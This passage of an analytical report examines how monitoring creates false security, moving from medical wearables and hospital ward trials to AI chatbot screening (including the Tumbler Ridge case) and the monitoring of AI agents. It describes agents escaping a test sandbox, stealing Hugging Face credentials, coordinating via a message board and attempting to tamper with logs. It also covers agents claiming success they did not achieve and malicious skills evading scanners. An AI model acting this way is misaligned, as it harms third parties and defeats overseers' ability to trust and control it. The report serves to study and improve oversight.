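The American Academy of Neurology's *AAN issues guidance on the use of wearable devices* (2026) likewise warns of "falsely reassuring results" from consumer devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not cleared. It also warns that the devices can increase anxiety, which might make some people seek help sooner. The guidance is expert opinion in a field with limited evidence, and it does not estimate how often the devices cause false reassurance or anxiety.

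People may also lower their guard at home when they use consumer infant monitors or glucose monitors. A parent may look into the cot less often because the baby wears an oxygen sensor. A person with diabetes may stop testing her blood before bed because she expects her glucose monitor to wake her if her sugar falls. If an alert then fails because the phone is muted or the sensor has lost its connection, the emergency may continue until morning.

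A report of a failed alert shows that the device missed an event, but not that people checked less because they had the device. The parent might have slept through the night even without the sensor, and the person with diabetes might not have tested her blood at 3 a.m. anyway. Until studies compare how often people check with and without the device, false reassurance remains a plausible risk of unknown size.

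The closest evidence on delayed help-seeking comes from the interviews with people who had a negative bowel cancer test. A single test months earlier is very different from a sensor that seems to confirm every minute that all is well. Continuous reassurance could have a stronger effect, but the interviews can't show whether it does.

### Trials on hospital wards

Hospital wards offer a better test because researchers can compare patients with and without a continuous monitor. Van Loon, van Zaane and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Invasive Continuous Respiratory Monitoring on General Hospital Wards*, found six studies of hospitals that introduced monitors of breathing or blood oxygen. In all six, the main outcome was less common during monitoring, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Four compared patients before and after the monitors were introduced, so other improvements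 in care could explain some of the difference.

The two randomised trials found little difference in outcomes between the monitored and control groups. In one, with 402 patients, 56% of those with a monitor had a serious adverse event, compared with 58% of those without. Only 16% of the monitored patients kept the monitor for the full 72 hours. In the other, with 1,214 patients, 6.7% of the monitored group went to intensive care, compared with 8.5% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than 95% of the control group had continuous heart monitoring, so that trial compared two levels of monitoring.

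Later reviews also disagree about the benefits. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* (Pan, Dowding and colleagues, 2026) cites one analysis of 14 studies that found a 39% lower risk of death with continuous monitoring, and another of 22 studies that found no significant difference in several outcomes. These averages give no sign that ward monitors do more harm than good, but they could still hide cases in which staff noticed a patient's deterioration later because a monitor stayed silent.

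Such cases may be uncommon because nurses on general wards make few checks that a monitor could replace. Van Loon and colleagues report that nurses there typically record vital signs only once a shift, or every 8 to 10 hours at best. Suppose they check every four hours and a patient needs help within one hour of a sudden deterioration. A scheduled check then has a 25% chance of coming in time. If the nurses relax and check every eight hours, the chance falls to 12.5%. A monitor that immediately caught about 15% of deteriorations would make up for this loss. Relaxing could do more harm in an intensive care unit, where staff watch patients much more closely and so catch more deteriorations without a monitor.

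Van Loon and colleagues tabulate intensive care admissions, serious events, length of stay, comfort and alarms, but not how often nurses looked at their patients. Pan and colleagues reviewed 35 studies with 65,029 patients and 323 clinicians, and focused on whether the devices were effective, efficient and satisfying to use. They conclude that monitors may save time. Saving time by recording fewer numbers by hand is a clear benefit, but if nurses save it by visiting patients less, they also have fewer chances to notice a problem that the monitor misses.

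*Challenges With Continuous Pulse Oximetry Monitoring and Wireless Clinician Notification Systems* (Harsha, Paul and colleagues, 2019) describes a Canadian trial that assigned 2,049 surgical patients either to standard care, with a nurse's assessment every four hours, or to the same care plus a wireless oxygen monitor. The trial's design kept the nurses' checks in both groups, but a nurse might still have delayed a visit or spent less time at the bedside because the monitor was quiet. Researchers could have counted such changes.

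After each alarm, the nurses filled in a form to record what they did. These forms measure compliance, although researchers couldn't find 236 of them. No form covered the hours without an alarm, when reliance would have shown.

Nurses also had several reasons not to rely on the monitor. Of the 1,030 patients assigned to it, 318 had at least one false alarm. Connections failed so often that the central screen sometimes showed no data, and the bedside unit beeped when it couldn't connect. As in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, these obvious faults may have kept the nurses checking. A quieter and more dependable monitor would help more patients directly, but nurses would also have more reason to relax.

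## How does false security arise when AI outputs are screened?

Companies that run AI chatbots screen conversations for signs that a user is planning violence, thinking about suicide or committing a crime. When the screening misses such signs, it causes harm through false security only if someone acts differently because the screening exists or because it raised no alarm. For example, a parent might ask fewer questions, a police officer might wait for a warning, or a company employee might assume that banning an account has dealt with the danger.

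### The path of a conversation

In documents from 2025 and 2026, OpenAI describes how it screens conversations with its chatbot, ChatGPT. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and to direct people in distress to helplines. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes a plan to move sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Separate classifiers block answers that go against the model's safety training, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025).

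OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the later stages. Automated systems search users' content and behaviour for possible violations. Trained staff read what these systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation, then dismiss the case, ban the account or ask for a more detailed review. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In self-harm cases, it may alert a parent or someone the user has chosen.

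| Check | When it happens | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses, or another model takes over | Before the answer | A harmful answer |
| A classifier blocks the answer | Before the user receives it | A harmful answer |
| Automated systems flag a conversation or account | During or after the chat | Further misuse |
| Staff review the flag and may ban the account | After the flag | Further misuse |
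| OpenAI alerts a parent, a chosen contact or the police | After human review | Harm outside the service |

The first two checks screen before execution, and the rest mostly review afterward. Blocking an answer may leave the danger unchanged, since a person in crisis is still in crisis after the model refuses a request. Only the last step informs anyone outside the company.

A parent who receives no alert can't tell whether there is no danger, the system missed it, the case is waiting for a reviewer, or a reviewer decided not to contact anyone. Suppose the automated system flags 90% of real crises, but reviewers send an alert for only a third of those. Families then receive alerts for 30% of crises. If the initial chance of a crisis was 1%, getting no alert lowers it only to about 0.7%. A parent told that the system "catches 90%" would think it had fallen to about 0.1%.

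### A danger spread over many messages

A single message may seem harmless even when the longer conversation around it shows a worrying pattern. Danger can also build up across separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a later request may appear benign to a system with no record of earlier warning signs.

The running score described earlier, which adds up evidence from each observation, can reveal a danger that no single message shows. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning to hurt someone, and each of eight messages is three times as likely to come from such a user as from anyone else. One message raises the chance of real danger to about 3 in 10,000, far too low to justify a referral. If the eight messages are independent pieces of evidence, together they raise it to about 40%. A monitor that judges each message separately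 would flag none of them.

However, messages in one chat are rarely independent. If the user is writing a crime novel, that explains all eight messages, so the true chance may be far below 40%. Investigators who read the chat after an attack already know that the user was not just writing a novel, so the signs look clearer to them than they could have looked at the time. To judge whether an earlier alarm was realistic, they would have to work out at which message a reader who didn't know the outcome would have raised it, and how many harmless users the same reader would have reported.

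OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of ChatGPT's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an unsafe answer many messages later. A parent who tests the chatbot with one worrying question and sees a good reply therefore learns little about how it would respond after several hours of conversation. OpenAI also said that its classifiers had sometimes underestimated how serious an answer was and failed to block it.

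In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that the model can consult in later chats. Its internal tests on long conversations showed a 50% improvement in safe responses when the danger was suicide or self-harm, and a 16% improvement when the user might hurt someone else. In tests that spanned several conversations, the gains were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI did not give the starting levels, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests measured the model's replies but not whether a reviewer or parent would have learned of the danger in time. The service keeps the summaries only for a limited period, which protects privacy but may miss warning signs that are months apart.

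### Self-harm and alerts to families

Experts write in a letter quoted in *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"* that the most acute suicidal crises typically resolve within 24 to 48 hours, and that human connection during this window can prevent deaths. An alert may need to arrive well before the window ends, because a person may be in the greatest danger near its start.

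In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his suicide (Axios, *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work*, 2025). *OpenAI announces parental controls for ChatGPT after teen suicide lawsuit* reports the lawsuit's claim that his conversations included 377 messages flagged for self-harm. Neither article says a court has confirmed that figure. If OpenAI's systems raised those flags while he was still using ChatGPT, they detected the danger many times and the failure was in escalation.

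His parents were among the people who might have acted sooner. But OpenAI did not yet offer parental alerts, so they had no reason to feel reassured when they didn't receive one. The company was not referring self-harm cases to the police either, because it wanted to respect users' privacy. Even if the allegations are correct, they describe a missed chance to help and possible harm from the chatbot's answers, not false-security harm.

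OpenAI began alerting parents in September 2025. *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a system in which a parent and a teenager link their accounts. When automated systems detect possible self-harm, a small team reviews the case. If the team sees signs of acute distress, it contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because it considers them better than staying silent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar system for adults, who can name a friend or relative to receive alerts.

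MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* reported that alerts to parents would probably arrive hours after the system flagged a conversation. By May 2026, OpenAI was aiming to review safety notifications in under an hour. That target doesn't show how long reviews actually take, and it leaves out the time before the flag and the time until someone reads the alert. Suppose a girl starts writing about suicide at 1:00 a.m., the system flags her third message at 1:30, and a reviewer sends an alert at 2:25. The review takes 55 minutes, which meets the target, but her father reads the alert when he wakes at 7:00, six hours after she started.

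BrightCanary's *ChatGPT Safety Notifications* describes a test in which someone set up an account for an invented 13-year-old and tried for several weeks to trigger alerts. The company, which sells a competing product, reports that the notifications failed. A test with one invented child can't show how often alerts fail for real families. A missing alert could mean that the software missed the messages or that a reviewer decided they weren't genuine, so an independent test would have to record both the software's flag and the reviewer's decision.

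Parents who have linked accounts know that a monitor exists, so false security is more plausible here than in the California case. Suppose a mother who talks to her son every evening has a 30% chance of discovering a crisis in time. If she relaxes once she has the alerts and her chance falls to 15%, the alerts would have to reach her in time in at least 18% of crises to make up the difference. If only half of crises leave any trace in ChatGPT, the alerts would have to reach her in time in 35% of those.

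There appears to be no study of whether parents with linked accounts ask less. An alert, or even the decision to set up the controls, could instead prompt a conversation. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that advised OpenAI, says in the company's announcement that the controls work best alongside regular conversations and active involvement. Families who follow this advice can still discover a problem without an alert. The system also tells a parent if a teenager unlinks the account, so the parent won't assume that monitoring is still on.

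### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school before killing herself, DW reports. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier without telling the police.

The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Israel National News, reported that the Tumbler Ridge shooter described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025 and set off automated alerts. Some OpenAI employees wanted to notify the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI confirmed after the shooting that it had considered a referral. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company concluded that her activity did not indicate "an imminent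 and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

According to this version of events, the automated system detected warning signs on the first account months before the attack. The dispute is about escalation. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that families and other plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account believed its user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities. That remains an allegation, and in November 2026 OpenAI asked a US federal judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits.

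Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that he was "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police, according to DW. He apologized knowing what followed, so his apology doesn't settle whether the reviewers had enough evidence in June 2025. OpenAI has nevertheless changed its approach. Under its referral rules, as the company described them in April 2026, a threat can be credible and imminent even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack.

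The second failure was that OpenAI's system for stopping banned users from returning missed the shooter. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI discovered her other account only after the police had named her. Once the company bans an account, it can learn nothing more about the person from that account. A lack of alerts from the system that looks for returning users is reassuring only if the system usually finds them. Employees may have felt a false security that the ban had dealt with the risk, but there is no public evidence that they did.

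Even without a warning from OpenAI, police and relatives might have acted sooner. Police had visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooting*, and had once taken her for assessment under the Mental Health Act, according to CTV News' *Here's what we know about the Tumbler Ridge shooter*. They had also seized guns from the home and returned them after a successful court petition. But Global News (2026) reports that police had never seized the two guns they believed she used in the attack. A warning from OpenAI could have added to what police knew, but nobody can say with confidence that it would have prevented the shooting.

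These accounts don't show that police or relatives knew of OpenAI's monitoring, or did less because they received no warning from it. OpenAI described its policy of referring some threats to the police in a blog post in August 2025, two months after the ban, and officers in British Columbia seem unlikely to have been relying on such referrals. The case is therefore weak evidence of harm from false security, but important evidence about escalation and how a banned user can return.

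Official findings could change this assessment. British Columbia's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June 2026 and ordered OpenAI to produce information in September, and the company is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the magazine Mother Jones does not describe the sources for its account of the shooter's alleged conversations. OpenAI has lost a bid to keep the chat logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. The logs may help show when the shooter began planning, which is needed to calculate any detection delay, and whether the second account contained signs that the screening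 missed.

The lawsuits could also affect how much a company's silence should reassure outsiders. One plaintiff argues that OpenAI had a duty to warn, similar to a psychotherapist's duty to protect people whom a patient threatens. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, as McIntyre reports. If AI companies have no duty to warn, police have even less reason to take the lack of a report as a sign of safety. A legal duty would probably produce more warnings, but police could then come to expect a warning whenever there is danger.

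### An espionage campaign found by its pattern

Criminal use of an AI model can also look harmless one request at a time. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Each technical task looked legitimate on its own, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection in mid-September 2025.

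Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations as appropriate. It doesn't say when the campaign began, so the detection delay is unknown, but the ten days show how much longer an investigation can take than a theft. In one of the report's examples, Claude needs two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database, and the human operator spends five to 20 minutes reviewing the results. A victim's deadline for acting could therefore pass in an afternoon, long before anyone had mapped the whole campaign.

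Anthropic's report attributes 80% to 90% of the tactical work to Claude. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that outsiders have questioned Anthropic's claims. The attackers used Anthropic's own product, and only Anthropic can see most of the evidence.

The victims' own security teams might have found the intrusions sooner. They could have known that Anthropic monitors its service, but it would be odd for a company to watch its own network less closely for that reason, and Anthropic reports no such effect. Some victims may have learned of the attack only because Anthropic contacted them, and for them a late warning was better than none.

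Anthropic doesn't rely on automated tools alone to find misuse. Its *Threat Intelligence* also lists its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Using these other sources limits the harm if a detector consistently misses some kind of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases show that screening finds real misuse, but they can't show how many operations went unnoticed.

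### What screening can find, and what it costs

The best reply to worries about false security is that some dangers would never be noticed without screening. For example, a teenager may tell a chatbot something she has told nobody else. If nobody else would have found the danger, screening can't make people less vigilant about it, so even a detector that catches one such case in ten is an improvement, unless its presence encourages more risk or its false alarms do harm.

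Lowering the threshold for alerts would catch more cases, but it would also burden people who pose no threat. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 flagged accounts, ten of which belong to people who would go on to attack someone. With a strict threshold, they send the police 50 names, including four of the ten. With a looser one, they send 1,000, including eight. The police learn of four more attackers, but also receive the names of 946 more people who would have hurt nobody. The extra reports could also delay the response to urgent ones, as in the nurse's queue of stroke alarms.

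OpenAI has argued that unnecessary referrals to police raise privacy concerns and can cause distress when officers arrive at someone's home unannounced, according to CityNews. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny* disagree about how to weigh these concerns. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies violence prevention, acknowledged the privacy problem but called the decision not to refer the Tumbler Ridge shooter "a missed opportunity". Cynthia Khoo, a human rights lawyer, warned against AI companies becoming "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement".

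Al-Sibai reports in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that many users reacted angrily when they learned that OpenAI scans conversations and may report threats. If people stop confiding in a chatbot because they fear being reported, the monitor will have less to detect, and a lack of alerts will be weaker evidence of safety. Some might turn to a friend or doctor instead, and others might tell nobody. The size of either effect is unknown.

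Trusted Contact reduces the loss of privacy because adults choose whether to enrol and whom to name. ChatGPT also tells the user that it may notify the contact. The notification gives only the general reason for concern, without a chat transcript, and encourages the contact to check in. The contact must then find out how serious the danger is, so the protection depends on how quickly that person responds.

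## How does false security arise when AI agents' actions are monitored?

An AI agent can run a command, send a payment or delete a file by itself, whereas a chatbot's dangerous answer does no damage outside the chat until someone acts on it. If a monitor misses an agent's first harmful step, the damage may be done before the step can be checked again. People may still skip a check because of a lack of alerts, a "scanned" label or the agent's own report of success.

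### Why agents leave so little time

An attack in July 2026 shows how fast agents can work. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. Some agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, including 7,677 on 11 July. The agents averaged one action every 11 seconds that day, though many of them shared the work. A person who needed 30 seconds to read each action would take 64 hours to read all the actions from 11 July.

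The damage also happened quickly. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents first obtained internal secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. By 05:04, 26 minutes later, working credentials were on a message board the agents shared.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* gives payments, deleted data and sent messages as examples of actions that can't be undone. It argues that an agent needs closer real-time monitoring when the stakes are higher, its actions are harder to reverse, or it has more tools and memory. Password theft is partly reversible, because the owner can change the password but can't take back data already downloaded with it.

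Harm can also come from a series of ordinary steps. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent that needed a missing file left a note on a shared server that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" A monitor would have had little reason to block that note. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, and by 26 May agents had used information from these notes to reach the internet. Partnership on AI recommends checks before each action, during execution and across several steps, because no single check catches every kind of failure.

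Hugging Face also had trouble connecting the signs. Several of its security systems produced signals during the attack, noze reports, but the company did not raise their priority or combine them in time. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that AI agents increase both the number of routes an attacker can try and the amount of evidence that defenders must interpret. Defenders therefore need longer to review the evidence but have less time to do it.

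### Screening before execution and review after it

Suppose the company in the database example replaces its hourly monitor with a reviewer who finishes examining each leak 30 minutes after it starts. She recognises every leak and then cuts off the agent immediately. But a five-minute leak ends 25 minutes before she finishes. If all leaks take five minutes, her event-level recall is 100%, but she doesn't prevent any records from leaking.

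Now suppose the company screens each command before execution instead, and the screen recognises 60% of leaks at the first copy command but never recognises the rest. If records leave at a steady pace, the two methods save these shares of them on average:

| Length of leak | Review after 30 minutes | Screening | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 30 minutes | 0% | 60% | 60% |
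| 1 hour | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 2.5 hours | 80% | 60% | 92% |
| 10 hours | 95% | 60% | 98% |

The review saves more than this screen once a leak lasts longer than 75 minutes. If a leak lasts less than half an hour, the company only learns from the review what it has lost, but it can still warn customers and fix the cause.

The review does harm if it replaces a check that worked in time. Suppose a manager used to approve every bulk export, which stopped half of the five-minute leaks. The company drops the approval because the review "catches everything". It now prevents none of these leaks, but staff may not notice the problem because the review still detects and correctly reports every one. OpenAI's current goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign would be fast enough for an intrusion that develops over days, but not for a five-minute leak.

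A slow review can still limit a long attack. At Hugging Face, a 30-minute review would have finished four minutes after the first credentials reached the message board. But the agents didn't run their own commands on a Hugging Face server until 16:07, more than 11 hours later. Cancelling the credentials in the meantime might have blocked some of what followed, although the agents were also trying other ways in.

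Even when screening stops an event, part of it may already have got through. Suppose leaking a company's records takes 20 commands, each copying an equal share, and a screen has an independent 20% chance of recognising each command. The screen stops 99% of leaks before they finish, but on average about four commands get through first, and the company loses a fifth of its records.

Screening every command also takes time and money. If an agent issues 2,000 commands a day and the screen takes two seconds for each, the agent waits 67 minutes a day. If the screen wrongly holds 1% of harmless commands and a person needs five minutes to clear each one, that adds another 100 minutes. Partnership on AI notes that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent itself.

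A company can reduce these drawbacks by holding only the riskiest actions for review. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines actions that need elevated permissions before the agent carries them out. The mode blocks risky actions or asks the user to confirm them. In preliminary experiments on records of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested. However, the company was testing its own product on an incident it already understood, and the report gives no false alarm rate.

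This kind of screen doesn't examine ordinary steps, so someone still has to look for harmful sequences of them. If the company stops reading the agent's log because "anything dangerous needs permission", it gives up the check most likely to reveal such a sequence.

Screens can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to a model on the company's own servers.

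### Scanners on skill marketplaces

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a task such as summarising a spreadsheet. People publish skills on public hubs, and an agent that uses a skill follows it with whatever access the agent has to files and networks. In February 2026, researchers uncovered a campaign that had distributed hundreds of malicious skills through a hub called ClawHub. Several hubs now scan skills automatically and show users the results before they install one.

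These scanners check skills before they run, so a correct warning can prevent all of the harm. But if a scanner misses a malicious skill, that skill can do damage each time the agent uses it.

In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested four scanners that hubs use and two from the wider community. They ran them on seven collections of skills and tried three AI models in the scanners that need one. Their breakdown lists 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, or 1,477 in all, although the abstract gives a total of 1,147. Of the malicious skills, 243 came from public hubs, and researchers had built the other 643 as test cases.

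The best scanner in use at a hub missed 4.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of benign ones. A community scanner did best overall, missing 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagging 6.3% of benign ones.

A clean result from such a scanner is good evidence that a skill is not malicious. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones, or about 1 in 630. If the best hub scanner performs equally well on those skills, a clean result lowers the chance that a skill is malicious to about 1 in 10,500. The 1 in 630 figure could be too low, because the earlier study counted only the malicious skills that its researchers recognised, and scanners may miss the same ones. It could also be too high, because Yang and colleagues used stricter criteria and judged only 95 of the 157 to be clearly malicious.

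A scanner's performance can also depend heavily on the AI model it uses. AI-Infra-Guard, one of ClawHub's scanners, had an F1 score of 0.79 with one model and 0.16 with another on 95 malicious and 34 benign skills from public hubs. F1 combines the share of malicious skills that a scanner flags with the share of its flags that are correct. These scores imply that the scanner caught at least 62 of the 95 malicious skills with the better model and at most 11 with the other.

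That difference could decide whether a "scanned" label does harm. Suppose a careful user who reads a skill's files would recognise 40% of malicious skills herself, but she stops reading once a hub marks skills as "scanned". She is safer if the scanner uses the better model, which catches at least 65%, and less safe if it uses the other, which catches at most 12%. She can't tell from the label which model the hub used.

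The absence of a warning is even weaker evidence that a skill is safe on a hub that doesn't scan its skills. Yang and colleagues list no scanner for SkillsMP, which indexes over four million skill files. Someone used to ClawHub might assume that a SkillsMP skill without a warning had passed a check, even though nobody had checked it.

In some of the misses they examined, the scanner had detected the malicious behaviour but rated it too mild to block the skill, or had discarded its own correct finding at a later stage. In such cases, a user who reads the detailed report may learn something that a simple verdict omits.

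Too many warnings can instead cause alarm fatigue. Another ClawHub scanner, skillspector, advises against installing 45.8% of the skills it has analysed. If 1 in 630 skills is malicious, only about 1 in 118 warnings from even the best hub scanner would be correct.

Yang and colleagues compared the scanners' verdicts with labels for each skill. They didn't observe people choosing skills, so they couldn't measure how many users read less carefully because of a scan.

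### When an agent reports success that did not happen

An agent's message that it has finished a task can reassure people just as a detector's silence can. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studies "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the system's records show that it hasn't. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated his reservation and refunded $686, but the database contains no such change. A crash would have prompted him to try again. If the reservation was for the next morning, he may not learn of the problem until he gets to the airport.

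Advani analysed 9,876 runs of customer service agents on tau2-bench, a set of simulated tasks with software that checks the final state of the system. The last two columns below are calculated from his counts, on the assumption that every successful run ended with a claim of success.

| Type of task | Failed runs | Share of failures that claimed success | Chance of failure before reading the message | Chance of failure after a claim of success |
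|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 of 1,797 | 45% | 22% | 11% |
| Retail | 895 of 4,029 | 47% | 22% | 12% |
| Telecom | 442 of 4,050 | 3% | 11% | 0.4% |

For airline and retail tasks, a confident final message lowers the estimated chance that a run failed by only about half. The message is even less reassuring if some successful runs ended without one.

The telecom agents' claims were far more reliable. In those tasks, a simulated user could independently check whether the agent's actions had worked. Advani suggests that such checking may be a good defence, but would need results from more settings to show that it caused the difference. If it did, customers could trust the agent's message only as long as someone kept checking.

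His second test used AppWorld, which has tasks involving email, payments and other personal apps. The agent explicitly recorded an outcome in 1,879 failed runs, and in 75.8% of those it recorded a success. The figure excludes runs with no recorded outcome and comes from older models such as GPT-4o, so it is a poor guide to how often current agents record success after failing.

A company might ask another AI model to judge whether the agent has succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on 295 of the customer service runs, with several versions of the instructions. Even with the full task specification, none reached an AUROC above 0.65 (random guessing gets 0.5). The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence of success.

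Much simpler detectors, which look for patterns in the words or commands, scored 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. When each method could flag the same number of runs, these detectors found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. But the detectors had been trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark, and the judges hadn't. Newer judges might also do better than the ones he tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

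Confident language tends to sway AI judges, and it may sway customers too. A company might stop comparing a sample of runs with its database because an AI judge now reads every conversation. The same misleading sentence could then fool both the customer and the judge, and the company would no longer be checking the facts.

The customers in tau2-bench are simulated, and AppWorld measures only whether the agent's recorded outcome is true. Neither test shows how often real people would have checked a refund or booking, or whether a confident message would have stopped them from checking.

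### Timelines of the 2026 incidents

Investigators can sometimes date each stage of the real incidents of 2026. The table separates the agents' takeover of a software package server at OpenAI from their later attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's dates come from its technical report, and Hugging Face's come from its disclosure and noze's summary. The third column covers tests in which Anthropic's Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Most of its dates come from Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Times are in UTC.

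| Stage | Takeover of OpenAI's package server | Attack on Hugging Face | Breaches during Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 26 June | 11 July, 04:38 (first secrets disclosed) | April, for the earliest |
| First signal | 27 June, monitoring alert | Hugging Face: during the attack. OpenAI: 19 July, 12:03, alert about related activity | 23 July, in a review of past tests |
| Recognition | 27 June in part, 5 July in full | Hugging Face: by 13 July. OpenAI: 20 July | All three by 24 July |
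| Containment | 5 July, server taken offline | Hugging Face: 13 July, network access cut. OpenAI: from 19 July, tests stopped | 23 July, cyber tests suspended |
| Notification | 6 July, to the server software's developer | Hugging Face: 16 July, to the public. OpenAI: 20 July, to Hugging Face | 27 July, to the affected organisations |
| Who found it | OpenAI's monitoring and incident staff | Hugging Face's AI-assisted detection | Anthropic, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident |

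Hugging Face cut the agents off less than two and a half days after its server first disclosed secrets. OpenAI's alert came more than eight days after that disclosure and concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had therefore discovered the attack independently, about a week before OpenAI recognised its models' part in it.

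*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days that outsiders spent at OpenAI's premises examining the agents' behaviour. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and says that agents tried to tamper with logs. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed changed the logs shown to its monitors. The outside investigation makes the timeline more credible, though most of the dates still come from the companies involved.

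These delays alone don't show that monitoring or isolation led anyone to drop a check, look less carefully or accept more risk.

### What OpenAI noticed and what it allowed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents probing the research network. Staff traced the probing to a test of hacking skills and advised that there was no need to stop it.

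The package server failed on 4 July, and the next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access. They rebuilt the server, fixed the flaws they had found and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again six minutes after midnight on 8 July. The incident response leaders did not yet understand the message board's significance.

The June alert came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so the main problem at that point was a weak response to a correct alarm. OpenAI doesn't explain why the staff let the test continue. They may have trusted the sandbox to contain it or thought probing a network was normal in a hacking test. Only the first explanation would involve unjustified confidence in a protection.

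The repaired server could also have created false security. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Anyone who saw those failures might have concluded that the repair had worked, but there is no evidence that staff saw them or watched less closely as a result.

The risks OpenAI accepted are the best evidence of excessive trust. To measure what the models could do, it switched off some of its usual safeguards during the tests, including classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity, and relied on the sandbox for protection. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning had also focused mainly on internal coding agents, not on research tests like these.

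This resembles the case of the company that gives its agent more access because it has a monitor. OpenAI would presumably have changed the test or watched it more closely if it had known how weak the isolation was, though this is an inference. However, OpenAI was relying on a barrier here, not on a lack of alerts from a detector. Even in a better sandbox, it would have needed to switch off the classifiers to measure the models' full abilities.

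OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, which suggests earlier detection was technically possible. But the company reached this conclusion after studying the incident in detail, so it may overestimate how well the same monitoring would catch an unfamiliar attack.

### Hugging Face and the organisations in Anthropic's tests

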